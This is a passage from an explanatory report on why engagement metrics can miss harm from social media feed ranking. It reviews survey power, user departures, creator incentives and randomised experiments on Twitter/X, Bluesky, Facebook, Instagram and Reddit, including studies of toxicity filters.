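An ordinary survey would probably miss the harm too. With 10,000 people in each group, the expected difference is 15 cases against 10, which is only one standard error, so the survey has roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 80,000 answers per group, even if everybody answered accurately. If 1% of unharmed people wrongly reported the harm, the smaller survey would record about 115 cases against 110, and the difference would be only a third of a standard error.

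A survey can detect harm much more reliably if the company knows which users are at risk, but the engagement metric can still miss it. Suppose all the harm falls on an identifiable 5% of users, such as those with a history of eating disorders. A survey of 10,000 of them in each group would find about 300 cases in one and 200 in the other, a difference of about 4.5 standard errors. Mean use would fall by 0.5%, which is less than its standard error of 0.63% even when all 50,000 at-risk people in each group are included. The low correlation in *Changing or stable?* suggests that identifying such users in advance may be hard.

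### Harmed users who leave

A service's average engagement can rise when users leave because it has harmed them. Suppose 90 contented users spend 60 minutes a day on a service and 10 distressed users spend 20, for an average of 56 minutes. If the distressed users leave, the average rises to 60, although total use has fallen and the remaining users are no better off.

A randomised test can avoid this error by counting users who leave during the test as having zero engagement, but it can't include people who left before it began. If a feature drove away the users it hurt most last year, a test of it this year will recruit only those who could tolerate it. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* that standard models of recommendation leave out the possibility that dissatisfied users leave for good.

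Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows how departures can make a test's results misleading even when the test tracks them. In Ma's model, new users arrive in every period and each existing user leaves with probability (1 − q)(1 − e), where q is the quality of the recommendations, measured by something like click rate, and e is a hidden trait that makes some users more likely to stay.

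In one simulation, a change raises q from 0.25 to 0.44 for a minority of current users and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for the majority. In a one-period test, average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 and the share of users leaving falls from 14.1% to 13.6%, so the company would launch the change. In the model, it eventually has 3.5% fewer users and an average quality of 0.611, lower than before the change. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period because the loss among the majority builds up slowly.

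People in this model leave because their recommendations are poor, not because they were harmed, and Ma offers no field data on harmed users. The model does show that a test of a change can give the wrong result because it measures the mix of users the old system retained.

### What creators learn to make

Ranking also affects what people post. In a commentary in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* (*Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*), Clementson (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated too much on whether a ranked feed changes its viewer's beliefs. Ranking rewards some messages, which teaches people which posts spread and gradually changes the information available to everyone. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with natural selection.

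This could help explain why experiments on viewers have had different results. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months, while a later experiment on X found that its algorithmic feed shifted some opinions. On Clementson's account, feeds can seriously damage the supply of information even if they do little to persuade viewers in the short term.

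An experiment that assigns individual viewers to different feeds underestimates the harm when ranking changes what creators post, because both groups see posts from the same creators. Suppose 5% of all posts are hostile. A chronological feed shows them in that proportion and an engagement-ranked feed shows twice as many, so an early test compares 10% with 5%. Creators then notice what gets replies, and hostile posts rise to 10% of everything posted. A second test compares 20% with 10%, a difference of 10 percentage points. Without engagement ranking, the figure would have stayed at 5%, so the true effect is 15 points. The test misses the other 5 points because the chronological feed has also become more hostile. A long-term holdout has the same defect.

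Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this problem to testing whether surges in demand cause blackouts. If researchers overload a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they overload enough of them, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. In both cases the two groups look alike, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that demand doesn't matter. Social media users affect one another in similar ways. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through an algorithm and shared. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes another way the groups affect each other, in which viewers in the test group engage with an item and so change its performance data and what the control group sees.

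This explains how a harm could escape detection, but doesn't show that one has occurred. An experiment that finds no effect is equally consistent with no harm. The evidence that ranking changes what people produce is partly testimony, such as Bejar's remark to TIME about children posting suggestive content: "The minors didn't begin that way, but the product design taught them that." Creators do at least have an incentive to adapt. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* notes that Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and TikTok showed them counts of positive reactions but not of negative ones. X may lower a post's score for predicted blocks and mutes, but the post's author sees mostly positive reactions. Even Budak and colleagues, who doubt many claims about social media, accept that it could in theory push news producers towards sensational or highly partisan material.

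Creators can also leave a platform. In the model of *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024), a platform assigns every user to their favourite creators, which maximises engagement at that moment. Creators with too few viewers then leave, users who depended on them follow, and the losses can spread. Engagement measured at the start doesn't reflect these later losses.

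Some experimental designs can measure creators' responses. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) randomised clusters, each made up of a creator and their connections, changed the ranking in the connections' feeds and measured what the creator did. Another design splits creators and viewers into separate groups, so that viewers in each group see only posts by that group's creators.

That separation can reduce viewing time. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a large short-video platform, using the same ranking system in every group so that any difference had to come from the design. In a group with 10% of viewers, cutting the share of creators available to them from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time for new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large. A company can allow for this reduction, but it would also have to run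 the test long enough for creators to adapt, and examine what they post as well as how much.

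## Do people value what engagement-based ranking shows them?

Researchers can check whether engagement reflects what people value by showing them posts from their own feeds and asking whether they want more posts like these. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, as part of the audit that found ranking amplified hostile political posts.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

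A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant, and covered the page so that nobody saw them before the survey. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw the two sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see others like it, which emotions the author expressed and which emotions they felt. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, its hostility and how it made them feel about each side.

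The chronological tweets came from accounts the person had chosen to follow, so the comparison partly separates the effect of ranking from the effect of that choice. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.1 SD small.

| What users reported | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
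|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Author's hostility towards an opposing political group | +0.24 SD |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing group | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

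Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey (happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety) when they read the ranked tweets, and anger increased the most. The researchers had predicted that the ranked tweets would leave people happier and less angry, because platforms select algorithms that keep users coming back.

Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, so the overall gain came from other topics or from a different mix of topics. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform. A team looking only at time spent would therefore have counted the ranking as an improvement and missed that users preferred the chronological political tweets.

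The ratings have some weaknesses. Participants judged tweets one at a time, whereas people normally scroll past many without stopping. The participants came from a site for paid online work, and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Readers may misjudge an author's tone, although the language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar results when it labelled the tweets' emotions and politics. The survey recorded how people felt about the opposing side just after reading a tweet, so it can't show whether the feeling lasted.

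### What happens if a feed follows stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by users' stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user said they wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The simulated feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It expressed less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed.

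However, almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Suppose a Democrat's feed contains three tweets attacking Republicans, which the reader wants, and three attacking Democrats, which the reader doesn't want. Ranking by stated preference would halve the number of hostile tweets, but all the remaining ones would attack Republicans. In the study, readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the simulated feed and the engagement-based one.

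In the Facebook audit described in *The Inversion Problem*, by contrast, the ranking's bias towards friends of the same race or religion went against users' stated preferences. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference. If so, asking people to reflect won't remove it, and a feed could satisfy its users while still adding to hostility between groups.

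The simulation could only choose from about twenty tweets, and engagement-based ranking had already selected around half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It still followed users' answers, but it added a judgement about hostility that users had not made.

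Survey results also depend on which preference the survey asks about. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and were less inclined to use the service again. A survey that asked only about enjoyment would therefore favour the recommendations that people considered a worse use of their time.

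### Why a feed can drift away from its users' values

People sometimes reply to a post because they object to it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, investigated whether this could explain what X shows. In September and October 2024, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and tolerance. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from X's ranked "For You" feed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

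The researchers then measured which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed. They compared the resulting order of values with each user's own, using a rank correlation, which is +1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. Posts from followed accounts broadly matched users' values, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values that the ranking amplified had an average correlation of −0.150 with users' own.

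| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of these actions, yet the ranking code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At a weight of 27, replies supply about two-thirds of the total score, assuming the predictions are accurate on average and every other action counts the same as a like. Under the August 2026 weights, which count a reply ten times as much as a like, their share would be about 42%. A small number of arguments could therefore strongly influence what people see.

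Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, goes further and reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts don't support that claim. They suggest that some kinds of engagement are much better evidence of what people value than others, and that a platform could improve its ranking by changing how much weight it gives each kind.

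The evidence for the role of replies is also thin. The study was observational, and its data on personal engagement included only 961 labelled actions by 149 people, so the reply figures probably rest on about 65 replies. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037). In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Epstein told Gault (2026) that the parties might differ because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats more often engage with posts they oppose. Epstein and colleagues say an experiment is needed to establish whether replies cause the mismatch.

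Users also underestimated the mismatch. On average, both Democrats and Republicans thought the ranking favoured posts somewhat in line with their values. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people weight the values they wanted to see, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from their existing engagement-based ones.

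A feed can also fill with posts that its user never engages with, because other people engaged with them. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built an engagement-based feed on the social network Bluesky that let them separate posts chosen for their popularity across the whole platform from posts chosen using the user's own network and past behaviour. At the peak, 15.8% of the posts from the platform-wide source were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from the user's network. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or highly charged posts. Small groups elsewhere on Bluesky produced most of the engagement that spread them.

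### What changes when people get a different feed

The Bluesky study randomly assigned 2,000 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed recent posts in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to encourage constructive discussion.

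Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed had its largest effects on moral outrage and political content. It showed roughly 37% more of this content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% increase after the election.

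The engagement-based feed also changed how people saw one another. Compared with users of the chronological feed, its users thought their own political group disliked the other side more, especially after the election. They were also worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the university's two accounts differ on whether they overestimated or underestimated it. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight reports the reverse, that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Brady explains there that people saw toxic posts start fights and concluded that others must disapprove of them, which fits the second account.

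After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed. Brady describes the overall experience as comparable and in some respects better. This is evidence against the idea that users must give up enjoyment to see less toxic content. It is weaker evidence about whether they would stay, because the study required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Of the 1,834 people who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study. The dropout rate was 17.2% for the diversified feed, 19.7% for the engagement-based one and 21.8% for the chronological one. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

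The new feed described by Brady and colleagues penalised posts likely to be toxic, so some reduction in toxic content was built in, although Kellogg Insight presents the fall as achieved without specific instructions to moderate content. The changes in enjoyment and in what people believed about others are more informative, because the design did not guarantee them.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate experiment on how X's actual ranking system affects users' opinions. In the summer of 2023, the experiment randomly assigned American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD and moved an index of opinions on policy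 and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of those who switched regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not.

The ranked feed had no significant effect on people's well-being, their party identification or their affective polarization, which is the gap between their feelings towards their own party and towards the other one. These results are evidence against the stronger claims about what engagement-based ranking does to people, at least over seven weeks. They also suggest that the dislike Twitter users reported after reading particular tweets may not build up into a lasting change. Whether a shift in opinion is harmful depends on the opinions and on how people came to hold them.

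Switching in the other direction, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, did not change people's political opinions. Similarly, in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, a chronological feed reduced engagement without a detectable change in political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people on the ranked feed began following conservative activists and continued to follow them after the ranking was turned off, so turning off an algorithm doesn't necessarily undo its earlier effects.

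Taken together, the experiments show no consistent relationship between engagement and the other outcomes.

| Change of feed | Engagement | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020: ranked to chronological | Fell | No detectable change in political attitudes or polarization |
| X, 2023: chronological to ranked | +0.14 SD | Some opinions became more conservative; no significant change in polarization |
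| X, 2023: ranked to chronological | −0.06 SD, not statistically significant | No significant change in opinions or polarization |
| Bluesky, 2024: engagement-based instead of chronological | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More outrage in the feed; people thought others were more hostile |

The Bluesky result deserves less weight because the rules on minimum use may have hidden a difference in engagement. Even so, a company that saw only the middle column could not have inferred the right-hand column from it. On Facebook and Instagram, engagement fell with no measurable change in attitudes, while on X it rose modestly alongside a change in opinions that the metric was not designed to detect.

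### Why a chronological feed is not a harm-free baseline

Platforms reasonably reply that people like the alternative even less. In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in Australia that when people switch to a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction drops sharply. He said such a feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". At the time, Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off.

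Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, objects that the law's supporters want less engagement, so its loss can't count as an argument against the law. This answers Mosseri's point about engagement but not his point about satisfaction. Users report their own satisfaction, so a large fall in it would be evidence that ranking does something they value. It would also fit the Twitter audit, where people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. The strength of this evidence depends on what Instagram asked, whom it asked and how soon after the switch. Satisfied users may also still be spreading harm to others, as the simulated feed that kept attacks on the other side illustrates.

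Mosseri's point about brands follows from arithmetic. Suppose someone follows 95 friends who each post once a day and five publishers who each post 40 times a day. The publishers supply 200 of the 295 daily posts, or 68%, so about 34 of every 50 posts the user reads in a chronological feed will come from them. Ordering by time is also a ranking rule, and it favours whoever posts most. Removing Instagram's ranking wouldn't stop professional accounts from posting so much, even if, as Constantin argues, Instagram created this problem by rewarding them for it.

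Chronological feeds can also remove protections. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, they increased the share of views that went to untrustworthy content. On Twitter and Bluesky, however, they contained less anger or outrage than engagement-based feeds. A company could therefore reduce one kind of harmful content and increase another with the same change, and it would not see either effect in its engagement metrics.

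The ranking also affects the baseline, the chronological feed. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years follows accounts that it suggested, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed. If the ranking led people to follow angrier accounts, both feeds that Milli and colleagues compared would be angrier as a result, and the difference between them would understate the ranking's total effect. This error adds to the similar one that arises when creators learn what the ranking rewards.

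Studies define "chronological" differently. The Twitter audit used recent tweets from followed accounts, so it measured how far ranking departed from what each user had chosen to follow. The Bluesky experiment drew its chronological feed from posts across the whole platform, and the feed's mix of content closely matched what people on Bluesky were posting. An increase in outrage in that experiment therefore means more outrage than on Bluesky as a whole, not necessarily more than a user would have seen from their own network.

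Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once, so a null result can hide effects that cancel each other out. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment that kept X's ranked feed but moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down. Unlike switching whole feeds, moving these posts affected how people felt about the opposing party.

The right comparison depends on the decision being made. For Australia's proposal, a chronological feed is a sensible baseline because users who turned ranking off would get one. A company deciding whether to lower the weight on replies should instead compare its present ranking with the same ranking under the new weight. The present ranking could beat a chronological feed and still allow harm that the lower weight would prevent.

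## In experiments, do engagement and well-being move together?

Engagement can stand in for well-being only if the two rise and fall together. When Gauthier and colleagues switched X users from a chronological feed to the ranked one, engagement rose but well-being didn't measurably change. Other researchers have tested whether the two move together by making narrower changes to a feed or by paying people to give up a service.

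Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram. They reported the political effects in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) and the emotional effects in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Stray, Baker and colleagues tried five new ranking methods on three services at once (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026).

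In two further experiments, researchers hid toxic (rude, disrespectful or hostile) posts. A co-author described the first, from 2022, in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports the second, which measured symptoms of anxiety and depression.

| Change | People | Use | Mood or mental health | Other outcomes |
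|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | −37 minutes a day | Better by 0.060 SD | Little or no change in political views |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | −20 minutes a day | Better by 0.041 SD | Little or no change in political views |
| Less partisan hostility on X, 2024 | 727 | No significant change | Less anger and sadness while scrolling; no significant difference afterwards | Warmth towards the other party +2.1 degrees |
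| More partisan hostility on X, 2024 | 529 | No significant change | More anger and sadness while scrolling; no significant difference afterwards | Warmth towards the other party −2.5 degrees |
| Five new ranking methods, 2024–25 | 9,386 | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 minutes a day | No effect found (−0.003 SD) | Polarization −0.027 SD; reported experiences worse by 0.038 SD |
| Hiding toxic posts, 2022 | 742 | Facebook time −9%; engagement index −0.054 SD | Tested in a separate survey, with mixed results | Users' own posts became less toxic |
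| Hiding toxic posts, 2024–25 | 664 | Not studied | Worse by 0.15 SD | Loneliness +0.34 SD |

The rows report results for different measures and different people, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable, but the directions of the effects are informative. In the first two rows, the researchers paid people to cut their use, so the fall in use was the treatment. In the other rows, people could use the services as much as they liked, which is closer to what a company sees when it tests a new ranking.

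### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

Allcott and colleagues recruited Americans who used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $25 a week. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the November 2020 election, and the rest for only the first of those weeks, so the two groups differed by five weeks of access. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about leaving social media. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

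Some people in the six-week group went back early, and on a typical day 15–20% of the group used the service, compared with about 90% of the other group. To correct for this, the researchers in effect divided the difference between the groups by the share of use that the payment removed. For Facebook that share was 0.871, so a difference of about 0.052 SD becomes an estimated improvement of 0.060 SD for someone who stays away completely.

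These improvements are small. Averaged over the three feelings and both services, they are equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The Instagram result is weaker, with a p-value of 0.016 taken alone, but the corresponding figure after adjusting for the 61 outcomes tested is 0.14, above the researchers' preset threshold of 0.05.

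People who left Facebook used other phone apps for about three-quarters of the time they saved, and people who left Instagram did so for all of it. If leaving Instagram did make people feel better, a fall in total screen time can't be the reason. The estimates compare Facebook or Instagram with whatever people used instead, such as TikTok or YouTube, rather than with being offline.

Heavy users of either service didn't gain significantly more from leaving than lighter users. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for other women and for men were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. This result is tentative and needs further study, because the researchers hadn't planned the comparison and the difference between the groups falls just short of significance (p = 0.062).

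Leaving also had drawbacks. People took less part in politics, mainly online. Those who left Facebook knew less general news, although Allcott and Gentzkow report that they may also have believed less online misinformation. Lower use therefore came with a slightly better mood but less knowledge of the news, and counting the minutes saved doesn't help weigh one against the other.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who agreed to leave for $25 a week may have lost less by leaving than others would have. The experiment is still much better evidence than a comparison of heavy and light users. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

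### Moving hostile political posts

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension they had built to intercept each participant's "For You" feed. A language model checked the feed's political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan hostility, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices. The extension could move any post that expressed at least four of them. *Science* published a version of their paper in 2025.

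The team ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. After three days without any change, the team pushed these posts far down one treatment group's feeds for a week, which cut exposure by 91%. For the same length of time, the other treatment group saw extra hostile posts that agreed with their views, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after the experiment. Warmth rose by 2.11 degrees in the first group and fell by 2.48 in the second.

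People also answered short surveys in the feed about how they felt as they scrolled. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 among people shown fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts among people shown more. By the end of the experiment, neither group differed significantly from its controls in the emotions people associated with the past week's reading. The changes in mood were probably brief, but the change in attitude lasted at least until the final survey.

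The researchers found no significant effect on engagement, measured by sessions, time spent, likes, reposts and replies. They conclude that any effect is probably small, but their repost data don't support this well. People reposted 1.07% of posts when the extension added hostile ones, compared with 0.52% in the control group, and 0.46% when it pushed hostile posts down, compared with 0.74%. In a trial of this size, these differences could easily be chance, but they could also be real, and a company would notice if its repost rate doubled. It is safer to conclude that the sample was large enough to detect changes in feeling but too small to show whether engagement changed.

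### Five ranking methods on three services

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test. They invited other researchers to propose ranking methods that might improve relations between political groups, and a panel of judges chose three. The team added two of its own. The five methods were:

- **Uprank Bridging** moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
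- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** does the same, and also moves down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces the most political fifth of a feed with posts that defy political stereotypes, such as a well-known conservative praising a Democrat.
- **Diverse Approval** replaces posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model expects both average Democrats and average Republicans to value.
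- **Add News** inserts stories from 95 credible news organisations across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

A browser extension applied one of these methods, or none, to each participant's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but three of the methods started about a month late. Of the 9,386 people in the sample, 5,700 answered a survey just before the presidential election and 3,739 answered another in January. The team measured well-being with the WHO-5, five questions about feelings such as cheerfulness and calm over the past two weeks.

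Across all five methods, an index of hostility between parties fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one, normally about 40 degrees on a 100-degree scale, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The estimates suggest people became slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. Reported experiences on the services, such as making a meaningful connection or seeing something upsetting, worsened by 0.038 SD. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence, but they report a small rise in general trust in other people.

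The table shows the results for each method, which are more informative than the averages. Effects on polarization, experiences and well-being are in standard deviations, and effects on time are in minutes a day. A dagger marks results with p below 0.05.

| Method | Polarization | Experiences | Well-being | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
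| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.013 | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.016 | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

"Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" raised time spent on X by 0.48 minutes a day, and "Diverse Approval" lowered it by 0.51. Participants spent about three minutes a day on X in their desktop browsers, so each change was around a sixth of their use. Neither method had a detectable effect on well-being. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and "Add News" had almost the same effect on polarization and similar effects on time spent on Facebook, but only "Add News" significantly worsened people's experiences. A company that ranked the five methods by time spent would have learned very little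 about their other effects.

Stray and colleagues present −0.37, −0.20 and +0.32 minutes as the average effects of all five methods on time spent on Facebook, Reddit and X, but their supplementary tables give the same numbers, to within 0.001, for the two bridging methods alone. A simple average of the five separate effects on X is only +0.13 minutes. The bridging methods do seem to have increased time on X, but the +0.32 figure probably doesn't describe the other three methods.

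In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, their own summary of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the researchers say they don't know why use rose on X and fell on Facebook. They suggest that people's experiences worsened because nobody had tested the new feeds on users beforehand, or because news about the other party is depressing. They also conclude that a platform can't assume its current ranking is the best available compromise between its business and its users' interests, since some changes may improve both.

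### Hiding toxic posts, and what it did to engagement

In the summer of 2022, 742 people installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, X and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, it also hid posts and comments that a classifier predicted at least two people in ten would call toxic. Over six weeks, this group spent about 9% less time on Facebook than the control group and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. An index of nine kinds of engagement across the three services fell by 0.054 standard deviations.

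People made up for part of the lost time on other services, such as Reddit. Each company therefore loses more user time from moderation than social media as a whole does. According to ProMarket, this may lead companies to moderate too little. For people with filtered feeds, the posts they wrote were also less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written. Other people on the service could therefore have benefited from the filtering, even though it made the filtered users less active.

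The fall in engagement doesn't show whether the filtered users were worse off. To test this, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity. People were 18% more likely to open the comments when the posts were more toxic. The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid for a later task reading similar posts. A higher price suggests that the posts are less pleasant to read. The results were mixed, but participants wanted more money after seeing some toxic posts, even though toxicity made them more likely to open the comments.

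This is the conflict in the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, where an item appeals to impulse without being worth the user's time. A feed without such posts might therefore be less engaging and better for its readers. In 2024 and 2025, researchers directly tested whether it is better for them.

### A filter that seems to have made people feel worse

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit in two waves, during the 2024 presidential campaign and in the summer of 2025. Their extension hid posts and comments that at least a third of people would probably call toxic. One version also hid posts that treated a group as inferior or less human. Before the trial and six weeks later, participants completed the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8, questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression.

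The trial had two kinds of control group, one with unchanged feeds and one where the extension hid a similar amount of content at random, to check whether missing posts alone made people feel worse. The toxicity filter cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%.

Symptoms rose by 0.15 SD in the filtered group compared with the two control groups combined (p = 0.003). Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale. At the start, 31% of participants scored above the cut-off for moderate symptoms on at least one scale, and the filter raised that share by an estimated 12.1 percentage points. A score above the cut-off isn't a diagnosis, and a one-point rise can be enough to put someone above it. Still, the average effect was more than twice as large as the improvement from leaving Facebook.

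Hiding posts at random didn't have this effect. Symptoms in the random-hiding group were 0.08 SD lower than in the group with unchanged feeds (standard error 0.08). The plausible range is therefore about −0.24 to +0.08 SD, which excludes the 0.15 SD rise that toxicity filtering caused. Compared with random hiding alone, the toxicity filter raised symptoms by 0.20 SD. Together these figures imply a rise of roughly 0.12 SD compared with hiding nothing, so the headline result is partly due to the random-hiding group doing slightly better than the rest.

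The researchers attribute the result to loneliness. An insult on social media often comes from a friend or a political ally, and readers learn from it what people they know are arguing about. Among toxic political posts on Facebook, 48% favoured the reader's own party, 11% favoured the other one, and the rest were unclear. Similarly, in the Twitter audit's simulated feed, readers who chose their own posts kept the attacks on the other side. Removing these posts may leave someone feeling that nobody is fighting for what they care about.

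Several results fit this account. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, while anger and fear of missing out hardly changed. The increase in symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from personal contacts. It was close to zero for independents (0.03 SD) and for people who mainly used Reddit (0.01 SD), where users gather around topics rather than friends.

But the evidence for loneliness is weaker than the evidence for the rise in symptoms. The researchers added the question after the first wave had finished its six-week survey, so the 0.34 SD estimate comes from only 342 responses, or about 171 people answering twice. When they included later answers from the first wave, the estimate fell to 0.21 SD. People reported their loneliness and their symptoms in the same survey, so becoming depressed may have made them feel lonely rather than the other way round. The researchers also did not randomly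 assign people to have more friends in their feeds, and people who had more may differ in other ways.

The trial also measured effects only on readers. Moderation also protects the people toxic posts attack and may prevent violence offline, so Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating these posts. They suggest that platforms could put a warning on a toxic post and let readers decide whether to open it, or treat posts from friends more leniently than posts from public figures. They didn't test either idea.

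### How much weight can one trial bear?

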